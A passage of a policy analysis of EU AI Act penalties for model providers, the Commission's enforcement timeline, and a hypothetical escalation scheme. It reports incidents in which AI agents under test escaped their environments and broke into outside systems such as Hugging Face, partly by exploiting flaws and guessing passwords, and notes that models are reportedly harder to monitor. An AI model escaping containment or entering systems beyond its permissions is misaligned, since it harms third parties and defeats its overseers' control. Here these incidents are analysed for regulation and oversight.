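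Fault is harder to judge in accidents with agents, because an agent's escape from a test does not prove that its developer was careless. The Commission would have to look at what staff knew and did beforehand. A configuration error that leaves a hacking test connected to the internet, as in Anthropic's case, looks like possible negligence. The Commission would still have to show that the error infringed a duty, most likely the duty to mitigate systemic risks.

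### One ceiling for every breach

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. With T for turnover:

maximum fine = max(0.03 × T, €15 million)

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million (€15 million / 0.03). Below that, the fixed amount applies, and above it, the percentage does.

| Turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
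|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The formula is therefore harshest on small companies. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum fine is one and a half times its yearly revenue. Article 99, which sets the fines for most other breaches of the Act, applies the lower of the two amounts to small and medium-sized companies. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, extended that relief to slightly larger "small mid-cap" companies for most fines but did not change Article 101. The start-up would have to rely on the requirement that fines be proportionate to get a lower fine.

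For a provider that belongs to a larger group, the maximum fine depends on whose turnover counts. Article 99 refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", which in EU competition law can include a parent company, while Article 101 refers only to the turnover of "providers". If a laboratory with a turnover of €2 billion belongs to a group with a turnover of €200 billion, its maximum fine is €60 million if only its own turnover counts and €6 billion if the group's does. The Commission has good reason to count the group's turnover, since a group could otherwise limit its fines by putting its models in a subsidiary with little revenue.

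Article 99 also has tiers of fines, which Article 101 lacks. The table applies the amounts in *Chapter XII*, an online edition of the Act's penalty rules, to the same company with a turnover of €20 billion.

| Breach | Ceiling (whichever is higher) | Maximum for this company |
|---|---|---|
| AI system: a prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €1.4 billion |
| AI system: most other duties | €15 million or 3% | €600 million |
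| AI system: misleading an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €200 million |
| General-purpose model: any of the four grounds | €15 million or 3% | €600 million |

Misleading answers about a model carry the same maximum fine as failures to control its risks. A company that makes both a model and a chat assistant built on it could therefore risk €600 million for misleading the AI Office about the model, but only €200 million for misleading it about the assistant.

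Article 101 does not make clear whether the 3% limit applies to each infringement or to all of them together. A provider that neglected a risk, misled the Commission about it and then ignored an order has arguably committed three infringements.

For the AI systems that it supervises, the AI Office can also impose periodic penalty payments under *Article 75c*, which the Omnibus added. These can reach 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company fails to comply, for example by refusing an inspection. For a turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day. Article 101, which covers model providers, mentions periodic penalty payments when it lists the factors for setting an amount, but it grants only the power to fine. The implementing regulation also sets limitation periods for such payments, but it cannot create a power that the Act does not contain. A model provider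 that delays giving access therefore faces one fine at the end of a procedure, not a penalty that grows automatically each day.

### Setting the amount

With a single ceiling, all the grading takes place when the Commission sets the amount. Article 101 tells it to consider:

- the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement;
- the principles of proportionality and appropriateness;
- commitments that the provider made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice.

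The fine must also be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation sets a starting amount or a scale, but the Commission could write guidelines that do. Its 2006 guidelines for competition cases start from a share of the company's sales in the affected market and multiply it by the number of years the infringement lasted.

Article 101 also leaves open whether a company's commitments raise or lower its fine. A company that signed the Code of Practice and did most of what it promised can reasonably expect a smaller fine than one that did nothing. But the Commission could treat a broken promise as a reason for a larger fine, since the company knew exactly what it had to do.

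Article 99's longer list of factors for setting fines includes the company's size, the number of people affected, how well the company cooperated and whether it reported the infringement itself. Article 101 includes none of these. The Commission can probably still consider cooperation as part of proportionality, but a provider deciding whether to report a break-in has no written assurance that reporting it will reduce its fine.

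### From opening to decision

The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 sets out the steps towards a fine.

The Commission may open proceedings over any conduct that Article 101 lists. The regulation does not require a minimum level of evidence, a minimum number of incidents or an earlier warning. The Commission can also request information, test a model or order measures before it opens proceedings, so the investigation may be largely complete by then. The regulation does not require the Commission to announce that it has opened proceedings.

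Before it can impose a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. Neither text specifies what the findings must contain. For AI systems, Article 75c requires the AI Office to explain at this stage which measures it is considering. The same explanation would help a model provider decide what to offer.

The provider gets at least 21 days to reply in writing to the findings, up from 14 in the March draft, as PPC Land reported. The reply must be correct, complete and not misleading. It can have at most 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or somewhat under 40,000 words, with evidence in annexes that do not count towards the limit.

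The Commission can disregard late submissions. A document sent electronically counts as received only on the day the Commission acknowledges it, so one sent on the last evening may count as late. The regulation does not provide for the oral hearing that companies can request in EU competition cases.

After receiving the findings, the provider can ask for access to the Commission's file of evidence. The provider itself gets the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, but may not show it to their client. Any of them who takes a job with the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end must tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have the documents.

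This arrangement suits cases where the evidence comes from rivals. If the Commission compared one laboratory's safety tests with another's, experts for the first could check the comparison without revealing the second's secrets to it. The drawback is that the provider's own engineers, who understand the model best, cannot see all the evidence about it. Agreeing on who may read what also takes time, and the regulation does not pause the 21 days while this happens, although the provider can ask for an extension.

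The right of access excludes the internal documents and correspondence of the Commission, the AI Board and the Scientific Panel. A provider might therefore never see the qualified alert that led to its case, unless the Commission cites it in the preliminary findings.

People who voluntarily send documents to the Commission are taken to agree that it may give others access to them. The Commission can redact business secrets and, exceptionally, withhold a document whose disclosure would do too much harm. But the access rules are written mainly to protect companies' secrets, and an employee who leaked an internal message may worry more about being identified.

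The Commission either imposes a fine or closes the case by a decision, and it has no deadline for either. Article 101 requires it to inform the AI Board of fines only "as appropriate" and does not require it to publish them, whereas the Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on AI systems. The Commission will probably publish fines on model providers too, because the regulation lets it ask companies which parts of a decision contain business secrets.

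### How long the Commission has

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues or recurs, from when it stops. Formal steps in an investigation restart the period, but the total can never exceed ten years, not counting time when the Commission's decision is before the EU's Court of Justice.

If a provider ends an infringement on 1 March 2027, the Commission has until 1 March 2032 to fine it. A request for information on 1 June 2028 extends this deadline to 1 June 2033, and opening proceedings on 1 December 2030 extends it to 1 December 2035. A request for access to the model in 2034 would extend it to 2039, but the ten-year limit caps it at 1 March 2037. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it.

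The regulation does not say whether the Commission can fine conduct from before 2 August 2026, when Article 101 began to apply. This may affect OpenAI and Anthropic, because the break-ins they disclosed in July happened before that date. Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission was planning proceedings against both companies. Under a general principle of EU law, an authority can impose a penalty only if the law provided for it when the conduct took place. The Commission could answer that the duties already applied and that companies had known the size of the possible fines since 2024.

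A fine would be safer if it were based on a breach that lasted into August, such as the company's continued failure to correct a risk assessment or file an incident report. A fine for a misleading answer to one of the October requests would avoid the problem altogether.

A separate procedure will govern fines for AI systems under Article 75c. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the Commission published a draft on 12 October 2026 and planned to adopt it by the end of the year. The draft has a similar five-year period and ten-year limit, but it covers systems such as AI features in large online platforms and does not apply to proceedings against a company as the provider of a model.

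### Fines under the EU's other digital laws

The Commission's practice under two related laws is the closest guide to how it might use Article 101. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates the largest online platforms to keep markets open to competitors, and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover for a first infringement. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content and transparency on online platforms, and allows fines of up to 6%.

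| Company | Law | Proceedings opened | Fine | Months from opening to fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | DMA | 25 March 2024 | €500 million, 23 April 2025 | 13 |
| Meta | DMA | 25 March 2024 | €200 million, 23 April 2025 | 13 |
| X | DSA | 18 December 2023 | €120 million, 5 December 2025 | 24 |
| Google | DMA | Probably 25 March 2024 | €890 million, July 2026 | Probably 28 |

Tech Policy Press reported the Google fine but did not give the case's start date. The 28-month estimate assumes that the fine came from one of the first DMA cases against Google, which the Commission opened on the same day as those against Apple and Meta.

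Apple and Meta were each fined roughly 0.15% of their 2024 turnover, about a seventieth of the DMA's ceiling. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would pay €30 million at the same share of turnover, or about €9 million at the same share of the AI Act's ceiling. X's fine suggests that the Commission sometimes goes higher. Outside estimates put X's yearly revenue below $3 billion, which would make its fine about 5% of turnover. These few cases about app stores, advertising and platform transparency cannot predict how much the Commission would fine the provider of a dangerous model, but the ceiling alone is clearly a poor predictor.

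The timings are more worrying for AI. The DMA asks the Commission to aim for a decision within 12 months of opening proceedings. The Commission nearly managed this with Apple and Meta, but apparently took more than twice as long with Google. The AI Act has no such target. Proceedings opened in January 2027 would end in February 2028 at the faster pace and in May 2029 at the slower one, by which time the provider would probably have replaced the model more than once. A fine could still change how the provider tests its next models, but the Commission would need its other powers to deal with the danger from the model under investigation.

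Fining American companies also carries political risk. Tech Policy Press reports that after the Google decision President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face consequences. Researchers and civil society groups had urged the Commission to use its AI Act powers "with confidence and resolve", arguing that the regime's credibility depends on penalties in appropriate cases. The size of the Google fine suggests that the Commission will fine a large American company despite the risk of retaliation, but Article 101 does not oblige it to do so again.

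## Enforcement from August 2025 to December 2026

By 4 December 2026 the Commission had not fined any model provider or announced proceedings against one. It had spent a year in voluntary talks with companies, sent formal questions to more than 30 of them, and then pressed OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's break-ins. The questions to those two companies seem likely to lead to the Commission's first formal case.

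### The cooperative year

Until August 2026 the AI Office could ask a company for documents or for access to a model, but a company that refused, or answered carelessly, risked no fine. Mätzler saw the office's approach that year at first hand and describes it as "very cooperative", though his firm represents model providers, which benefited from it. He thinks the office expected providers to use the time to work out whether their models counted as general-purpose or systemic-risk models, draft the documentation, appoint an EU representative, and either sign the Code of Practice or meet its three chapters in some other way.

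There is little public evidence of how much signatories benefited from the Commission's promise to be more patient with them. When the office sent its first formal requests, it seems mainly to have spared companies that were already talking to it, and nothing suggests that signing the Code also helped. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the whole Code, and they are now the two companies closest to formal proceedings.

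The Commission's talks about cyber-capable models in the spring of 2026 show how much depended on each company's goodwill. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the same Code and owed the same duties. Yet by 11 May OpenAI had volunteered access to a new model, while the Commission's meetings with Anthropic had not touched on access, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). IAPP reported that Anthropic had also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA staff about the risks of Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, Commission and ENISA officials sounded calmer about this than reports of growing frustration had suggested.

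The results of the talks are hard to measure from outside. The best available figure is the number of companies that still needed a letter in August 2026, which was more than 30. The figure is high after a year, but it may overstate the problem because models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company that had not published a training summary was therefore not necessarily breaking the law. Arab 48 reports that experts consider each model's release date important for this reason when they interpret any step the Commission takes.

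### From the break-ins to the first questions

OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models on 30 July. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance complained to Tech Policy Press that Europe's response to the Hugging Face case "has been silence". This was a fair description of the public response, but both companies had told officials before they went public. By the end of July the Commission was saying it was in close contact with them (Newsquawk, *European Commission says it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI*). Newsquawk, a financial news service, added that regulators had usually taken months, not weeks, to reach a formal process after such statements, which has proved about right.

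The office sent its general requests on 24 August, and more incidents came to light while companies were answering. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes the break-ins by Gemini that Google disclosed on 18 September. The model had found information online and guessed login details that it took to be part of the exercise.

Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen addressed the Scientific Panel on 9 October. According to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, she mentioned incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organisations that evaluate models. In an interview published the same day, she confirmed that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. According to the German news agency dpa-AFX, she also said in the interview that some of the industry's dire warnings could be marketing, but that a company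 that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the questions to the two companies as an investigation into the break-ins. Constantin's summary of the report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) says that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office judged these insufficient and then sent formal requests. Constantin adds that her outlet, The Next Web, had not verified this.

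### Which questions went out when

The office may not have sent OpenAI and Anthropic anything new in October. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the office had sent requests on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, but the August questions on safety covered the same subjects. According to Constantin, she had told the Scientific Panel that these first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and included a question about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

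Virkkunen gave four journalists a clearer sequence in Lisbon on 9 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the largest companies had answered general questions, and the office had then sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents "last Friday", 6 November. In December, however, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission had contacted both companies in October about the breaches themselves.

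Virkkunen's account is the better evidence, because she spoke on the record about her own department's work. If she is right, the public learned in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received questions, and the office asked about the break-ins in detail only in November. *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), from the small French technology site KultureGeek, reports two requests to each company, which fits either account.

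Euronews is also the only original source for the claim that the office found the voluntary documents insufficient. The claim is plausible, since Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as required but that the reports did not give the office an overall picture. She said this was partly because the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, and admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

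### What the Commission wants to know

The November questions go further than the August ones. According to ECO and to a Rapporteur article that Uuk summarises, the Commission asked:

- how many incidents there had been, and which models had caused them;
- which of the incidents had affected the EU;
- how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices;
- what the company knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

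Monitoring matters beyond this case because a provider can report only the incidents it notices, and the Code's reporting deadlines start when it becomes aware of one. If monitoring gets worse, the office will receive fewer reports without any provider breaking a rule.

No public source reports that the office has asked Google or Meta similar questions about specific incidents, although Virkkunen had mentioned both in October and said in Lisbon that she knew of incidents at other companies. The office may have started with the cases it knew best. It has not explained its choice, which will be awkward if either of the companies it questioned argues that the Commission singled it out.

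### The planned proceedings

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, although the decision could slip to January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the case to concern the companies' assessment of risk during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

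KultureGeek, which relayed Bloomberg's report, wrote that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November but gave no source. The date is plausible because it falls 18 days after the 6 November questions and before the spokesperson said that replies had arrived.

If KultureGeek's date is right, the Commission began planning proceedings either before it had the companies' replies or within ten days of receiving them. This is understandable, since the companies had admitted the break-ins in July and the Commission does not have to prove anything before it opens proceedings. On that timeline, though, the replies may have had little influence on whether to open a case, and more on what the case would cover.

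Virkkunen had said in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that the Commission can then start investigations. She did not mention model evaluations, and the Commission's public statements about this case do not mention any either.

### The case in days

Times in the table are counted from 9 July, when OpenAI began the evaluation from which its agents escaped. Anthropic's break-ins happened on separate dates, so the table includes only the company's disclosure of them.

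| Step | Date | Days since 9 July | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's evaluation begins | 9 July 2026 | 0 | – |
| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 16 July | 7 | 7 |
| OpenAI says the agents were its own | 21 July | 12 | 5 |
| Anthropic discloses three break-ins | 30 July | 21 | 9 |
| The Commission's powers begin | 2 August | 24 | 3 |
| General requests to more than 30 companies | 24 August | 46 | 22 |
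| Euronews reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | 14 October | 97 | 51 |
| Specific questions about the incidents, on Virkkunen's account | 6 November | 120 | 23 |
| Replies arrive, according to KultureGeek | 24 November | 138 | 18 |
| Bloomberg reports planned proceedings | 4 December | 148 | 10 |
| End of the period in which Bloomberg expects proceedings | 31 January 2027 | 206 | 58 |

Most of the time passed before the office asked its detailed questions. According to Virkkunen, it asked them 108 days after OpenAI's announcement and 99 days after Anthropic's. The office's lack of powers explains only the first 12 days of the gap for OpenAI and the first 3 for Anthropic. If Bloomberg's sources are right that the requests were sent in October, and they were sent before Euronews wrote about them, the gap was 72 to 85 days for OpenAI and 63 to 76 for Anthropic.

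Some delay was reasonable, because the office had to read the companies' reports before it could ask good questions, and it was dealing with more than 30 other replies. Still, the office took two to four months to ask two cooperative companies about incidents they had announced themselves.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Any case about the break-ins will have to address Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes research, testing or development work on an AI system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 3 has a matching exception in its definition of a general-purpose model. Punto Informatico and Constantin both report that some legal experts think the Act does not apply because the agents escaped during internal tests. Four members of the European Parliament told the news agency AFP much the same.

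The exclusion leaves other EU law in place, so hacking does not become lawful because a laboratory was running a test. As Hardwareluxx notes, the exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 3 defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Commission would have to read this definition very broadly to include agents loose on the public internet, because OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to test inside closed environments and neither intended its agents to attack strangers.

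Three other arguments could bring the break-ins under the Act, and they are not equally strong.

### Escape as the trigger

A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Regnier made a similar statement to AFP.

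Article 2(8) excludes testing from the Act until a model is placed on the market or put into service, and it does not mention escape. A company whose agent breaks into a server has not supplied that agent to anyone, so the break-in does not place it on the market. The phrase about an impact on the EU market comes from the definition of systemic risk, which does not determine when the Act starts to apply. The intuition that the Act should cover escapes is still sound, because a company that has lost control of its agents is no longer just testing them, and people outside the laboratory are bearing the risk.

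The official's reading also produces an odd result. The Act would apply to a provider only once a test had gone wrong, so the provider would have no duty under the Act to secure the test against an escape beforehand.

The Commission would also have to show an effect on the EU market, but in November it was still asking which incidents had affected the EU. Hugging Face found that the intruders had not touched other customers' models and datasets. The replies may give the Commission better evidence, but the official apparently spoke about this example with more confidence than the Commission's knowledge justified.

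### Models already on sale

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance argues that the exclusion covers work done before a model reaches the market, so it should not protect tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face break-in.

This argument relies on an ordinary reading of Article 2(8), but it covers only some of the models. The second OpenAI model could fall outside it, as could each of Anthropic's three. The Commission's guidelines help a little, because they treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of one lifecycle. An unreleased version built by further training a released model would then count as the same model, but a model from a new training run would not. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the companies could argue that the Act distinguishes between versions.

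ECO reports that the Commission wants to know which models behaved unexpectedly. This may be the most important question in the case, because the answer determines how many of the break-ins the Commission can pursue without a dispute over the exclusion.

### A failure of risk assessment

The people who spoke to Bloomberg said that, even with an exemption for research, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On this view, the infringement would be the company's failure to foresee that a model with strong hacking skills might get out, or to act on that risk, rather than the break-in itself.

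The Act's text supports this better than it supports the escape argument. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its release and use. Recital 110 describes systemic risks as arising along a model's entire lifecycle, and recital 114 calls for appropriate measures throughout it. Article 52 can require a provider to notify the Commission before a model is finished, so the drafters expected some duties to begin before release. Virkkunen relied on the same idea in October when, according to Arab 48, she said that the rules cover the life cycle of models. This is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing.

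The best reply is that Article 55 applies to general-purpose models, and Article 3's definition of these excludes models used for research or development before release. If an unreleased model falls outside that definition, Article 55 does not require its developer to assess its risks. The word "development" in Article 55 would then refer to the past development of models the company later released. Recital 97 supports both sides because it contains both the word "always" and the research exemption.

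A court might well take a middle position, in which the duty covers risks from developing a model, but the Commission can enforce it only once the company has released that model. Nobody could then enforce the duty if a model was never released. Some of the most dangerous tests would escape enforcement, because companies may hold back a model when its abilities worry them.

The two better arguments can be combined for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model was on the market, OpenAI had to assess its risks, including the risk from a test that gave it a chance to attack outside systems. This looks like the safest basis for a first case. The Commission would still have to show that OpenAI assessed the risk badly or ignored it, since even a careful company can be surprised by an unknown software flaw. The same claim could be easier to prove against Anthropic, if its models were on the market. They had internet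 access because of a misconfiguration, which KultureGeek attributes to Anthropic's testing partner Irregular, and they got into other organisations' systems partly through weak passwords. A misconfigured test is easier to foresee than an unknown flaw, though Anthropic may argue that its contractor made the mistake.

Both companies promised in the Code to keep risks acceptable during development and internal use as well as after release. The Commission can take that promise into account when it judges their compliance, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities the Act excludes.

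No court has had to rule on any of this. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the office's questions instead of contesting them, and the office could reasonably ask about tests just to find out whether the models were on the market. Punto Informatico expects the Commission's broad reading to lead to the first legal disputes with the companies, and a fine would be most likely to start them.

### Pressure from Washington

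The companies in the first case are American, and the US government has objected strongly to European penalties on American technology firms. President Trump responded to the Commission's July fine on Google by threatening the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. The planned proceedings could increase these tensions, according to Bloomberg.

Nothing public shows that the threats have changed the AI Office's decisions. The possible delay to January has no stated reason, and the office may just need more time to read the replies. The Commission has some answers to the charge that it is targeting American companies, since it also sent formal requests to several Chinese companies, and Virkkunen pointed out in Lisbon that several US states were already investigating.

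The politics became less predictable in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI agreement, hoping that a weakened Trump would be more open to one. If the Commission wants an agreement with Washington, it has reason to time a case against two American laboratories carefully, but also to show that its own rules work.

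The laboratories have not attacked the rules in public. OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa told The Next Web that the company had "collaborated closely" with the Commission on the Act, and Google said it was dedicated to meeting all applicable rules. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, according to Soares. That will make it harder for these companies to present a European investigation into loss of control as hostile or unnecessary.

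### Calls for early use of the powers

Researchers and civil society groups, by contrast, asked for active enforcement in a letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and to Virkkunen just before the Commission's powers began. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". She wanted the request on record before the first decisions, so that nobody could dismiss it as criticism after the event.

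Her period runs from 2 November 2026 to 2 February 2027. Proceedings in December or January would fall within it, so the Commission is roughly on her schedule for opening a case, though it is far from imposing a penalty. She also wanted the office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. She thought cyber risk was a sensible place to start, but warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control merely because they had produced no visible warning. The case that has moved furthest, however, came after an incident.

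In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, sent an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government. Uuk reports that they asked for the "full escalation ladder" to follow the information requests, from evaluations to market removal and fines. The European Council has no formal role in enforcing the Act, so the letter can work only by making it politically easier for the Commission to act. The evidence so far also does not support the full demand, because the Commission could not justify removing a model from the market based on two companies' unexamined replies.

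The office's size limits how far it can follow any of this advice. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that it had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July, only 34 of whom worked on regulation and compliance. The total was about 20 higher than AFP reported in October. Touzet put the number working on enforcement at only about 35, which is why she wanted the office to focus on a few companies. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

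## Where the EU regime matches indicator-triggered escalation and where it departs

The groups that asked the European Council for the "full escalation ladder" want the Commission to use steps the Act already contains. But no rule in the Act moves a company up a step when a measured value crosses a threshold. The American reactor scheme has such rules for every column except the last. The table compares that scheme's five features with their closest EU equivalents.

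| Feature | Closest EU element | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Common measures | Training compute | One measure, used only for entry to the systemic-risk class |
| Published thresholds | 10²⁵ FLOP; risk tiers that companies write | Good at entry, weak above it |
| Regular reporting | Six-monthly model reports and yearly framework reviews under the Code | Partial: signatories only, and mostly prose |
| Preset response | Duties that start when a model enters the class | Present for companies, absent for the AI Office |
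| Defined way back down | Reassessment of designated models; binding commitments | Mostly absent |

### Measures and thresholds

Training compute is the only figure that every provider near the frontier has to estimate under the same definition. Within the systemic-risk class, each company chooses its own measures. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a survey of AI rules in several jurisdictions, finds that the Code of Practice demands measurable tiers and quantitative indicators but gives "insufficient operational guidance" on how to use them to manage risk in practice.

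The Code's drafters decided against common indicators. Article 56 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, calls for codes to include key performance indicators (KPIs) "as appropriate" and for signatories to report regularly on their performance against them. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) omits KPIs and says that stakeholders "should not expect the final adopted version of the Code to contain KPIs". It strengthens the reporting commitments instead, so the AI Office receives long documents from each company but few numbers it can compare across companies.

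*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems, claims that "no major framework has yet specified what 'acceptable risk' means in measurable terms". This is true of the AI Act, which leaves companies to define acceptable risk. For reactor safety, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does define it in measurable terms, using bands of core-damage risk.

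The EU regime matches indicator-triggered escalation most closely in its published thresholds, because anyone can read the 10²⁵ figure and most companies can tell which side of it their models are on. But the figure does not fully settle which models are in the systemic-risk class. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must have high-impact capabilities and also pose a systemic risk as Article 3 defines it. On that reading, a provider whose model is above the threshold could still argue that the model is not in the class.

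The class can also include models below the threshold. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it, partly because of the unusual kinds of input and output it handles. If a protein model counts as general-purpose at all, designating ESM3 on these grounds would be a fair use of the Annex XIII criteria, and the compute threshold alone would not have led to it.

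Above the entry threshold, the only other thresholds are the companies' tiers. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin correctly calls these "pre-determined", but the companies set them, and outsiders see at most a summary.

### Reports on a schedule

Signatories normally have to update the report on their most capable models every six months and review their frameworks every year, so the AI Office hears from them even when nothing has gone wrong, as the NRC does from reactor operators. A reactor operator reports 17 indicators every quarter, which gives the NRC 68 comparable values a year, while a signatory might send two model reports and one framework review, none of which has to present its results in a common format. Companies that have not signed have no reporting schedule.

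Before enforcement began, Lawfare suggested that the office send requests for information to all signatories, asking them to show how they were meeting their commitments. This would create a "routine supervisory baseline". In August the office wrote to a narrower group, mainly companies it was not already talking to.

### Triggers that bind companies

Under the EU regime, crossing the compute threshold, having a serious incident or reaching a higher risk tier automatically creates obligations for a company, but the AI Office does not have to act on the resulting notification, incident report or tier assessment.

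A few deadlines bind the office itself, such as the four months it has to answer a national authority about an AI system, but none of them is triggered by a sign of danger in a model. Among other restrictions, the office must evaluate a model before ordering mitigation, but a bad result does not oblige it to order anything. Lawfare describes the Act's three main powers as "designed to escalate in sequence". Officials talk about the powers in much the same way, but the text lets the Commission skip most steps.

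The closest thing to a preset response by the regulator is the Commission's announcement that companies that haven't signed the Code can expect more requests for information. Because this depends on whether a company has signed, a signatory with three break-ins starts from the same position as one with none.

### Getting back to routine oversight

A company can ask for a reassessment only if the Commission designated its model, not if the model entered the class through its training compute. The nearest equivalent for a company under investigation is to offer binding commitments, but it has to negotiate these without knowing what the Commission will accept. A reactor operator, by contrast, can read the inspection procedure it has to pass.

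Requests for information have no defined end either. Article 91 does not require the office to tell a company that its answers were satisfactory, so a company that has heard nothing for six months cannot tell whether the office is satisfied or has not yet reviewed them.

### The Hugging Face case under a preset table

The Hugging Face case illustrates these differences in practice, and it began earlier than the public first learned. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone describe OpenAI's own account, published on 26 August, in which models under test had used a software flaw to reach the open internet by 26 May and an internal team had noticed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, adds that OpenAI let the evaluation run. OpenAI later conceded that some of these early signals "could have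 triggered an earlier response".

Under the EU rules, the May escape was at most a near miss, since nothing suggests that it caused any of the harms that Article 3(49) lists. OpenAI had no deadline for reporting it, and the AI Office had no duty to react. After the July break-in, the Commission moved from informal contact to general questions in August, specific questions in the autumn and plans for formal proceedings in December.

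The next table is hypothetical, and no one has officially proposed its levels or deadlines. Its structure comes from the NRC's Action Matrix. Its only indicator is the number of times in the last four quarters that an agent left its test environment without permission. Providers would have to report each escape within five days of noticing it.

| Hypothetical level | What puts a provider there | What the AI Office does | Who meets the provider | Way back to Level 1 |
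|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No escapes | Reads the scheduled reports | No special meeting | – |
| 2 | An agent reached the internet but entered no outside system | Sends questions within five working days of the report | Head of the safety unit | Office accepts the provider's analysis of causes |
| 3 | Agents entered one outside organisation's systems | Also starts testing the model within 60 days of the report | Head of the AI Office | Provider passes the tests |
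| 4 | Agents entered two or more outside organisations' systems | Also decides, within 30 days of the test results, whether to order measures | The responsible commissioner | Provider passes the tests twice, six months apart |
| 5 | The Commission judges that nothing milder will work | Restricts, withdraws or recalls the model | The responsible commissioner | Conditions set in the order |

The head of the office could depart from the table if they gave written reasons. Level 5 depends on judgement, as Column 5 does for reactors, because a count of escapes cannot show that a recall is proportionate. The Level 3 tests would fall under the risk ground for evaluations in Article 92.

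Here is how the two approaches compare, assuming that the table and the office's powers had both been in force since May.

| Point in the case | EU steps actually taken | Hypothetical table |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May: OpenAI staff notice that agents have reached the internet | No deadline to report; the evaluation continues | Level 2: report by 31 May, questions by 5 June |
| 21 July: OpenAI says that its agents entered Hugging Face's systems | Informal contact, then specific questions in October or on 6 November | Level 3: report by 26 July, questions by 31 July |
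| Testing of the models | None known by 4 December | Starts by 24 September |
| End of extra scrutiny | No defined point | OpenAI passes the tests |

With the table, the office would have acted much sooner. It would have asked about the July break-in 98 days before 6 November, or 62 to 75 days before the requests that Bloomberg's sources place in October. The larger gain would have been the letter of 5 June, 34 days before the evaluation that led to the break-in. That letter might not have prevented anything, since OpenAI's own staff already knew about the escape and let the test continue, but the company would have had to explain that decision to a regulator while there was still time to change it.

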